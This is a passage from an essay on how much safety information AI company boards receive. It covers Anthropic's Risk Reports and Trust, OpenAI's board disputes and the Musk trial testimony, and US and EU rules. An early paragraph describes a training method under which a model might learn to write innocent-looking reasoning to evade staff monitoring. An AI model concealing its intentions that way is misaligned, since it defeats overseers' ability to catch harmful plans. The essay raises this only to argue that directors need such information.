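Directors should also know if a senior safety researcher asked for two more weeks, and why. Managers might leave this out to keep the paper short or to protect the researcher from a leak. They could withhold the name, but if they also leave out the objection, the directors will not know that someone who saw all the evidence disagreed.

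The paper can usually cover training in much less detail. Directors rarely need to know how a new method made the model better at writing software. But they would need to understand a method that rewards the model for how its written reasoning looks. Staff read that reasoning to catch a model planning something harmful, and a model trained this way might learn to write innocent reasoning regardless of what it was about to do. The method may therefore have ruined one of the company's main safety checks. Because a rival would also like to know about the method, the company could explain it in person to a small committee, but not telling directors at all would hide a reason to delay the launch.

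Anthropic may soon face a decision of this kind. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Whoever decides when to end the pause will have to judge whether those measures have caught up.

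### What METR saw at Anthropic

In 2026 METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models help build their successors, new ones could arrive faster than anyone can test them. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic let METR see data about training, such as the computing power used at each stage, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR also interviewed staff.

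Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR published this conclusion in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic told them it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

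One of Anthropic's redactions is strong evidence that directors and competitors can need the same facts. Mowshowitz notes that the company redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop research from speeding up further. A director would want that analysis to judge whether research will keep speeding up, and a rival would want it to see which obstacles to remove first.

It is weaker evidence that every redaction was necessary. Anthropic chose what to remove, and a company about to sell shares to the public may also want to hide alarming evidence. METR had the right to disclose when its findings depended on redacted material, which makes abuse harder, but readers still cannot check the evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged this problem and argued that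 the details could show other labs how to go faster. The redactions applied to what the public could read, so they do not show that Anthropic kept anything from its directors.

Brinsa gives a real example of a summary that hid how close a figure was to a safety threshold. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, it put its central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. A director who heard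 only "less than two" would have had no reason to ask whether they had.

METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that had problems with its sample size and wording. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, which it only summarised. Directors who saw the survey's result without the questions or the number of replies could not have found the survey's problems.

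On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In a document dated the day before, it had concluded, though with uncertainty, that its newest model did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true. Directors would need to see both to know that the company was worried about where its research was heading but did not think the current model had crossed the line.

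METR saw all this from August to October, and nobody has reported a leak from it. That suggests a company can show its secrets to a few carefully chosen outsiders, although attackers can still target those outsiders' computers. METR reported that attackers stole a key to publicly available models in 2026 and later probed its systems, but it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### Anthropic's board and its Trust

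Anthropic has both a board and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust can elect and remove directors for a majority of the board's authorised seats, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to sell shares to the public. After the share sale, a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the other directors.

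In practice the Trust's directors may not have a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) listed seven board seats in October 2026. Dario and Daniela Amodei, the chief executive and president, held two, and investors had elected Yasmin Razavi to a third. The Trust had chosen Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and its fourth seat was vacant. If the six directors split evenly, the chief executive could break the tie. Until the Trust fills its seat, its directors could know about a danger and still lose a vote to the managers they were questioning. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

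The 8 July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what both bodies receive. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on its models and safeguards. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer (McCandlish's post) approve the report and decide whether its assessment is good enough to justify releasing or developing models. They must then promptly give the board and the Trust their decision, the report and comments from staff who reviewed it. The comments are valuable because they may include objections that managers would have left out of a summary. But the directors normally receive all this after the decision has been made.

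The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. Directors should be suspicious of that argument, since every developer can make it about the others. To judge it, they would need to know how Anthropic's unreleased models compare with its rivals' models, and rivals would want that information too.

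The board also receives a quarterly update on staff reports that the company may have broken the policy, and is told promptly if a report proves true and involves a material safety risk. At least one director must receive any report about the responsible scaling officer. This gives directors a source of information that does not depend entirely on the executive in charge.

Trustees are not directors, so they lack a director's broad legal right to company information, though the Trust's power to appoint directors probably brings it within the circle of confidentiality. The policy, however, requires the company to brief the Trust regularly. According to Anthropic (2026), the company added this requirement in April, along with the Trust's powers to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. The board need only consult the Trust before changing the policy, though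 the trustees could respond by replacing directors. The trustees can also speak publicly without leaking, as they did in the closing commentary of the company's annual Public Benefit Report (Anthropic, 2026).

Under the policy, outside reviewers receive the same report as the board. Anthropic may remove only what the law or its legal rights require, so fear of leaks is not a reason to withhold information from them. Anthropic must also give the unredacted report to at least 200 employees. Until July it had promised this to all staff with ordinary clearance, but it narrowed the group as the company grew because some of the material was highly sensitive.

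Since those 200 people read the full report, it is hard to justify giving the board a less detailed one. Suppose each reader has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking it in a year, a figure chosen only for illustration. The chance of at least one leak is about 63%, and adding the four non-executive directors raises it to about 64%. A director with a serious conflict of interest would add much more risk, but the company could deal with that director separately without giving the others less information.

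### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. That September, OpenAI made it an independent committee without Altman, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI said that company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and that the committee could delay a release until they had dealt with its concerns. The full board was to receive periodic briefings.

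OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls the business, OpenAI Group. The committee belongs to the Foundation's board. Delaware's attorney general, who could have challenged the reorganisation, announced that the committee would keep the power to halt a release even if the model met the company's own standards. Kolter joined the Foundation's board but not the Group's. Under the agreement with the attorney general, he may attend the Group's board meetings as an observer and receive its safety information. Through him, the committee can hear the commercial arguments for a launch as well as the safety case.

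OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, mostly leaves it to the board's safety committee to ask for information. Managers decide whether safeguards are sufficient after hearing from an internal advisory group. The committee can observe the process, review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. These powers are strong, but directors can use them only if they know enough. Anthropic's policy is more specific about which documents its directors must receive, though OpenAI's committee has a clearer power to stop a launch.

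### Google DeepMind inside Alphabet

Google DeepMind is a division of Google, which Alphabet owns, and has no separate board of outside directors. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, as updated in 2025, warnings about dangerous capabilities go to internal councils of managers and specialists. The framework does not specify which results must reach Alphabet's board.

Alphabet's board has an audit and compliance committee that oversees major risks, and its directors can ask for whatever they like. But the committee also has to deal with Google's finances, privacy problems and antitrust cases. In 2024 shareholders proposed adding AI explicitly to the committee's charter, and the board opposed this. A board that receives few test results has few secrets to leak, but its directors will find it harder to notice when a summary is too reassuring.

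### What California, New York and the EU require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and make sure staff follow the rules. The law does not require the board to approve the framework or any release. But the state can seek penalties from a company that breaks its own framework, including any promise in it to inform the directors.

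One rule in SB 53 does guarantee directors some information. Large developers must let employees who work on critical safety risks report dangers anonymously inside the company, and must share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee accuses a director or officer of wrongdoing, the company need not share that report with the accused person. The board could therefore learn of an objection that managers had kept out of a release paper, though a quarterly report may arrive after the launch.

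New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After the governor and legislature agreed to amend it, its rules on published frameworks largely follow those in California's SB 53. Developers must report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. Neither law gives the board a specific role in approving a release.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more explicit about boards. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. Signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing how they handle the gravest risks, for example to a board committee or another suitable independent body. That body must receive assurance that the company's risk processes are adequate, but the Code does not list the test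 results the body should see. Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model that poses these risks, so the regulator may have a firmer right to a particular document than the Code gives the directors.

A director who reports a danger gets little protection in California or New York. California's SB 53 protects only employees. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection of its own, though the state's general statute covers employees, former employees and some contractors. The EU's whistleblower directive protects non-executive directors and has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but an American director who lost a seat on a Delaware board could still struggle to use it.

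### Investors, observers and rivals

A full report to the board is safer if nobody who receives it works for a competitor. In 2022, while on OpenAI's board, the venture capitalist Reid Hoffman co-founded Inflection AI, which built a competing chatbot. He was also a director of Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor. He left OpenAI's board in March 2023, saying he wanted to avoid conflicts with his firm's investments in companies that might use OpenAI's technology. There is no public evidence that he leaked anything, but for about a year he could learn OpenAI's plans while helping to start a rival.

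Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US antitrust law of 1914, generally forbids one person to be a director or officer of two competing corporations above a certain size, even if nobody proves that the person shared secrets. It makes exceptions where the competing business is small, such as less than 4% of each company's sales. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, left Apple's board in 2009 as the two companies became competitors and the Federal Trade Commission investigated. Steve Jobs said that Schmidt would have had to miss larger and larger parts of Apple's meetings. A conflicted director can therefore weaken a board without leaking anything, because the other directors lose that person's advice when they discuss areas where the companies compete.

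Board observers are a harder case. They can attend meetings and read board papers, but have no vote and usually none of a director's duties, so the company relies mainly on a contract to keep them quiet. Microsoft obtained an observer's seat at OpenAI after the upheaval of November 2023. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while regulators in several countries were examining the partnership, and said it no longer needed the role because the new board had made progress. Apple had reportedly been about to send an observer too, but press reports that month said it would not. OpenAI replaced these arrangements with regular meetings for partners and investors, where it could choose what to tell them.

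The Clayton Act mentions directors and officers, but not observers. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice argued in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that companies could not avoid the law by using observers instead. Their argument is a good one, since an observer reads the same papers as a director, but it does not bind the courts.

Removing a company's board observer does little to protect secrets if the company can get them another way. Under an agreement announced in October 2025, Microsoft, which was also developing its own models, could use OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until experts confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, whichever came first. Microsoft could therefore learn more about how OpenAI trained its models from this contract than most directors would from a board paper.

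Anthropic has kept its largest corporate investors further from the board. According to its share filing, the holders of its non-voting stock are mainly strategic business partners. Google, which competes with Anthropic through DeepMind, owned about 14% of the company in early 2025 but had no voting rights, board seat or board observer, according to court documents reported by the New York Times.

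Some conflicts of interest remain even when no director works for a direct rival. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its chairman, Bret Taylor, also ran Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents, and another director, Adam D'Angelo, ran Quora, whose Poe service offers models from several developers. Neither company was trying to build the most capable models, so the test results in a release paper would have been of limited use to them. Prices and launch dates would have been more useful, and a board can withhold those pages from such a director without weakening the safety review.

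## OpenAI's board: information that got out and information that never arrived

OpenAI's earlier directors had more troublesome outside ties than Taylor and D'Angelo did. Outsiders know a lot about the earlier directors because Elon Musk sued the company and several of them had to testify under oath.

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. He gave it about $38 million and left its board in February 2018. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own gain. The trial began in Oakland, California, on 28 April 2026. On 18 May the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI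 and Sam Altman* reported that Musk promised to appeal.

Musk lost because he missed the deadline for suing, so the verdict did not settle who had told the truth about OpenAI's board. The jurors also did not decide OpenAI's argument that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The testimony is still better evidence than interviews because lawyers could confront the witnesses with their own messages, but most of the important witnesses had taken a side in the quarrel.

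### Shivon Zilis and Elon Musk

Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist, became an unpaid, informal adviser to OpenAI in 2016. She met Musk there and later worked for three companies he ran, Tesla, Neuralink and SpaceX. She was a director of OpenAI from 2020 to 2023. She and Musk have four children, the eldest of whom are twins born in 2021.

In August and September 2017, OpenAI's founders were arguing about how to raise money. Zilis often told Musk and one of his employees, Sam Teller, what the other founders had said to her, according to Local News Matters. In one email that September, she told Musk that Brockman wanted to keep the non-profit structure. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* describes her as a board member at the time, but she did not join the board until 2020. Musk was co-chair of the board in 2017, so telling him about the founders' plans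 was not a leak.

Musk lost a director's right to information when he left the board in February 2018. Zilis texted him to ask whether she should stay "close and friendly to OpenAI to keep info flowing or begin to disassociate", adding that the "trust game" was about to get tricky. Luciano-Adams (2026) reported in *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial* that Musk told her to stay close but said he would try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla. On the day he resigned, Zilis also suggested that he might be able to get Sutskever. After that, she sometimes passed news about OpenAI to Musk and Teller.

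Zilis testified that she was trying to find out whether Musk still wanted to work with the other founders. That is a believable reason for asking him, but it doesn't explain why she expected trouble over trust. She was only an adviser at the time, so passing on OpenAI's secrets would probably not have been a board leak, though it might have broken a promise of confidentiality.

There is much less evidence about her years as a director. A lawyer asked whether her job had included funneling information to Musk while she was on the board, and she answered, "Certainly not." She also said she did not discuss her work at OpenAI with him during that time.

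None of the messages quoted in two news reports shows Zilis giving Musk board information while she was a director, although both reports suggest that she did. Gold, in *How a mother of Elon Musk's children became a key witness*, wrote that the evidence indicated she was a conduit until Musk started his own AI company in 2023. But the messages Gold quotes are from 2018, when Zilis was an adviser, and from 2023, when she told a friend why she was resigning. Michigan Public's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* describes messages in which a "then-board member", Zilis, appeared to keep Musk informed, but it does not quote or date them.

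OpenAI's lawyers had good reason to look for such a message, because they wanted to prove that Musk had known about the company's plans for years. They cross-examined Zilis at length and apparently relied mostly on older texts. This supports her denial but does not prove it, because she and Musk could have talked instead of writing. OpenAI also suspected that it had not seen everything. In October 2025 it was still pressing both of them for more of their communications, according to MLex's *Former OpenAI board member Zilis releases chats with Musk* (2025).

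### Did OpenAI approve of the channel?

OpenAI's founders knew that Zilis carried messages to Musk, and they used her for it. She testified that they were "kind of bad at speaking to each other sometimes", so they asked her to raise difficult subjects with Musk when he was in the right mood.

Altman also spoke to Musk directly. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) stated that Altman had kept Musk informed about fundraising through 2018. OpenAI also said Musk knew about the new for-profit company before its public announcement in March 2019 and had turned down a stake in it. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Altman said at the trial that he had kept Musk informed until Musk formed a competitor, xAI. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, disputed that Altman had told Musk the full scope of his plans.

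A company cannot reasonably call it a leak when someone passes on information that its executives wanted shared. But the founders presumably wanted Zilis to keep Musk friendly as a donor, and would not have agreed to her helping him recruit one of them. OpenAI also had a reason to exaggerate how much Musk knew, because its defence depended on what he knew, while Musk had a reason to play it down.

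In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), which decided what the jury could hear, the judge described Musk's relationship with Zilis as "highly relevant" to her credibility and to her "role as a conduit between Musk and OpenAI". The judge did not rule in the order that Zilis had leaked anything as a director.

### What Zilis did not tell the board

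Zilis worked openly for Musk, but the two had agreed not to reveal that he was the father of her twins. She told Altman and Brockman in July 2022, after learning that a news outlet was about to publish it. Brockman testified that she had described the relationship as entirely platonic. He said that other directors wanted to remove her, but that he and Altman voted to let her stay because they trusted her to keep the conflict with Musk under control.

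Telling the board earlier about her tie to Musk would not have given Zilis permission to share its secrets with him, because he had not appointed her and had no obvious place in her circle of confidentiality. But it would have let the other directors keep her out of discussions about Musk's companies, or ask her to agree to written rules about what she could tell him. Saying that she had a close personal tie to Musk would have been enough warning, without revealing anything about her children. After July 2022 the directors knew about the tie and kept her on the board anyway, so they share responsibility for any risk that remained.

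OpenAI also alleged that Zilis, while on its board, knew about Musk's plan for a competitor before it became public. OpenAI dates the start of xAI to March 2023. In texts to a friend, Zilis wrote that she had to resign because Musk's "effort has become well known", and that he would recruit from OpenAI. The texts suggest that she knew about the plan before others did, but they do not show how much she knew or for how long. If she knew Musk was preparing to hire OpenAI's researchers, her duty of loyalty should have led her to warn the board, or at least step down sooner. A policy against disclosing OpenAI's secrets would not have covered withholding Musk's plan from the board, because the plan was not OpenAI's secret.

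Zilis's votes do not suggest that she was simply following Musk's wishes. In 2023 she approved Microsoft's $10 billion investment, which Musk later made a central part of his lawsuit. When asked whether her loyalties were divided, she said her allegiance was to the best outcome for humanity (Hinchliffe, 2026, *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood*). OpenAI's charter has a similar aim, but a director who thinks a competitor would serve humanity better could give the same answer.

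### ChatGPT and the outside directors

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, joined the board in late 2021. In May 2024 she said on a podcast that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter (Fortune, 2024). She told the jury much the same thing in a video deposition, saying, "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things" (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*).

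Zilis was also a director at the time, and her testimony supports Toner's. She said that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Toner had voted to dismiss Altman and Zilis worked for his opponent, so neither witness was neutral. But they had different reasons to dislike him, and OpenAI has not claimed in its replies that he told them about the launch.

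Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also directors, and they almost certainly did not learn about their own product from Twitter. So the information had reached part of the board but not the outside directors, who were supposed to oversee the other three.

OpenAI's best defence is that ChatGPT did not seem important at the time. Taylor, the chairman, and Lawrence Summers, another director, wrote in the Economist in May 2024 that the company had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. BNN Bloomberg (2024) also described the launch as relatively quiet. Altman may have thought that a small demonstration was not a matter for the board. But OpenAI was offering the public a new way to use the model, and he could have told the directors in a short email.

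### Safety reviews and Altman's business interests

Toner's complaints about safety information are more serious. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*, she said Altman gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes on several occasions, which made it "basically impossible" to know how well those processes worked. In her deposition, she said he had not given the directors "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of the company's products.

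Some of the dispute concerned the Deployment Safety Board, a committee separate from the board of directors that OpenAI and Microsoft had created to review risky models before release. Toner testified to learning that Microsoft had released a version of an OpenAI model, which Local News Matters calls "ChatGPT-4", without the committee's approval. In November 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, which Toner said also had no review. Altman told the directors that it did not need one. If directors cannot rely on what they hear about a safety committee, its existence may make them less careful than they would be without it.

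Toner also said Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other companies, while he claimed to have no financial interest in OpenAI. Her remarks appear in *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)*, a transcript of part of the podcast. OpenAI has said the ownership was temporary and Altman had no financial interest in the fund.

The board discussed a proposed energy deal with Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman both had a stake. They disclosed their stakes and did not vote, but Zilis testified that the discussion still lacked candour and substance, and that she thought the deal was a big bet on an unproven technology. Brockman called the deal a non-binding plan for future agreements. Disclosing a conflict of interest gives directors reason to be careful, but they still need enough information about the deal to judge it.

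Tasha McCauley, another outside director, testified that she had heard of a "toxic culture" in which others copied dishonest behaviour, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She also described growing doubts about whether the non-profit's board was really overseeing the business.

### Altman's removal

On 17 November 2023 Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that former directors at the trial attributed the dismissal to a pattern of behaviour concerning his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight.

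Altman denied that he had lied to the board and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. He also doubted that a lack of candour fully explained his firing, because the directors asked him to come back the next morning, according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). But the directors may have believed what they said about him and still asked him back, because by then they were facing the possible collapse of the company.

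OpenAI's other reply relies on the law firm WilmerHale, which it hired to review the dismissal. Taylor said the review had found that the directors did not act because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. This is compatible with Toner's account, because a board can stop believing what the chief executive says about safety without having found an unsafe product. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. The judge did not let OpenAI's witnesses tell the jury that a prominent law firm had investigated independently, so the jury never tested WilmerHale's conclusions.

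### Sutskever's disappearing email

The directors who complained that Altman withheld information from them also kept their discussions about him secret. In the autumn of 2023, Sutskever told the three outside directors his concerns about Altman, and one of them, probably D'Angelo, asked for screenshots. Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo, which he opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other.

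Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was worried that it would leak, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a record of his testimony in October 2025. When Molo asked what he thought would happen if it leaked, Sutskever described his worry as a "generalized concern". He said he had not sent the memo to Altman because, if Altman had known about the discussions, Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear".

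Sutskever had some reason to think so, because he knew from experience that a critical director could lose her seat. In October 2023 Toner had published a paper that mentioned criticism of OpenAI's safeguards and, as Sutskever recalled, praised Anthropic. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI at the time, and Altman told Toner that the paper concerned him. Sutskever testified that he had discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board, and that he had supported the idea at some point. Toner's paper was public criticism, and nothing in the testimony suggests that it contained confidential information.

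Secrecy made the accusations much harder to check. Sutskever got most or all of his screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. His memo repeated her account of why Altman had left an earlier job, which she had heard from the executive Brad Lightcap. It also said Altman had misled her about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought of the safety committee's role. Sutskever asked neither Lightcap nor Kwon about these claims, and he admitted he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through a review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

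Murati gave evidence herself that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. So the memo's accusations were more than gossip, but the directors should have tested them before acting. They could have formed a committee and had an outside law firm interview Lightcap and Kwon. The interviews would probably have alerted Altman and given him time to organise his supporters. A few might still have been worth that risk, because the directors were about to dismiss the head of one of the world's most important AI companies. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

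Secrecy also hurt the directors after the dismissal, when they gave the staff and the public almost no examples of what Altman had done. McCauley testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them there had been an "evil coup". Publishing the memo would have exposed Murati and invited a lawsuit, but a short account of one or two well-supported incidents might have persuaded some employees. Most of the staff threatened to resign, and Altman returned within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

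### Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI safety researcher, said that he got into trouble for giving directors too much information. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written an internal memo the year before, warning that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its model weights or its most important research secrets. He first showed it to colleagues and a few managers. After a serious security incident some weeks later, he sent it to a couple of directors.

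According to Aschenbrenner, the company's leaders were angry that the memo had gone to the board, and HR gave him a formal warning. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, and he said the company told him the memo was a major reason it fired him rather than warning him again.

OpenAI accused Aschenbrenner of leaking. He said the accusation concerned a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comments after removing what he thought was sensitive. OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his dismissal, and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

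These accounts are hard to judge because neither side gave them under oath and OpenAI has not published the memo or the warning. Both could be partly true. Aschenbrenner may have broken a rule by sharing the planning document, and OpenAI may have punished him more severely because he had annoyed its leaders. But sending the security memo to directors was not a leak, since they were entitled to know about the company's weaknesses. If OpenAI did warn him for it, other employees would have learned to keep bad news from the board.

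### The 2023 intrusion

OpenAI's managers did tell the board about at least one serious security failure. In early 2023 a hacker got into the company's internal messaging system and stole details from an online forum where employees discussed new technology. The New York Times, which revealed the intrusion in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

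OpenAI executives told staff about the hack at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken nothing belonging to customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI either, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. OpenAI said it had dealt with the incident before Aschenbrenner joined, so the hack may not be what led him to write to the directors.

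The secret stayed out of the press for more than a year, although every employee at the meeting knew it. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, so it is impossible to tell whether a director was among them. Either way, telling the directors added little to the risk of a leak, as with Anthropic's risk reports. Outsiders had a reasonable case for hearing about the theft sooner, but the board needed to know whether or not the company told the public.

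### Leaking or under-informing?

The evidence that OpenAI under-informed its board is much stronger than the evidence that its directors leaked. Toner, McCauley and Zilis all testified that the board was poorly informed, and Toner and Zilis gave matching accounts about ChatGPT. The messages quoted from the trial do not show a director giving board secrets to a competitor. The best-known texts about keeping information flowing were sent two years before Zilis joined the board.

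Part of this difference may come from the evidence a trial produces. Directors who discover that managers have kept something from them have good reason to complain, while leaks usually stay hidden. Musk's lawyers also wanted to show that Altman was dishonest, so they questioned former directors about what he had hidden. They had little reason to ask about leaks to Musk, which would have embarrassed their own client.

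Unlike her sworn testimony, which the law required, Toner's podcast interview could count as a leak, because she described what the board had and had not heard. She said in the interview that she could not share all of her examples, which suggests she was trying to respect some limits. Her account embarrassed Altman, but it would not have helped anyone build a better model. OpenAI complained that she was revisiting old issues but has apparently not sued her.

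There is also little sign that Altman kept the outside directors uninformed because he feared leaks. He might have had reason to fear them, since the board at ChatGPT's launch included Zilis, who worked for Musk, and Reid Hoffman, who had co-founded a competing AI company that year. But Altman did not give this explanation in his testimony as reported. He could also have briefed Toner and McCauley without telling Zilis or Hoffman.

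### What has changed at OpenAI

OpenAI rebuilt its board after Altman's return. In March 2024 it appointed three new directors, gave Altman back his seat, and announced a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. In June it added Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, which gave the board someone who could judge a warning like Aschenbrenner's. Altman has since left the safety committee, and Microsoft has given up its observer seat.

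These changes address several of the old weaknesses. The hotline gives staff a way to report a problem without writing to directors directly, and the conflict policy should make it harder for a director to conceal a tie like the one between Zilis and Musk. But the public cannot tell whether directors now receive complete safety information. Taylor and Summers wrote in 2024 that they found Altman highly forthcoming, though Toner's complaint was that directors could not know what they were missing. At the time of her deposition, Toner still worried about the "fragility" of the Deployment Safety Board.

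The directors may also be less willing to confront Altman than their predecessors were. He testified that he had agreed to return only if the old board left and the new one was stable and "would work with me". He now runs both the foundation and the business it controls, and he sits on the board that chooses the chief executive.
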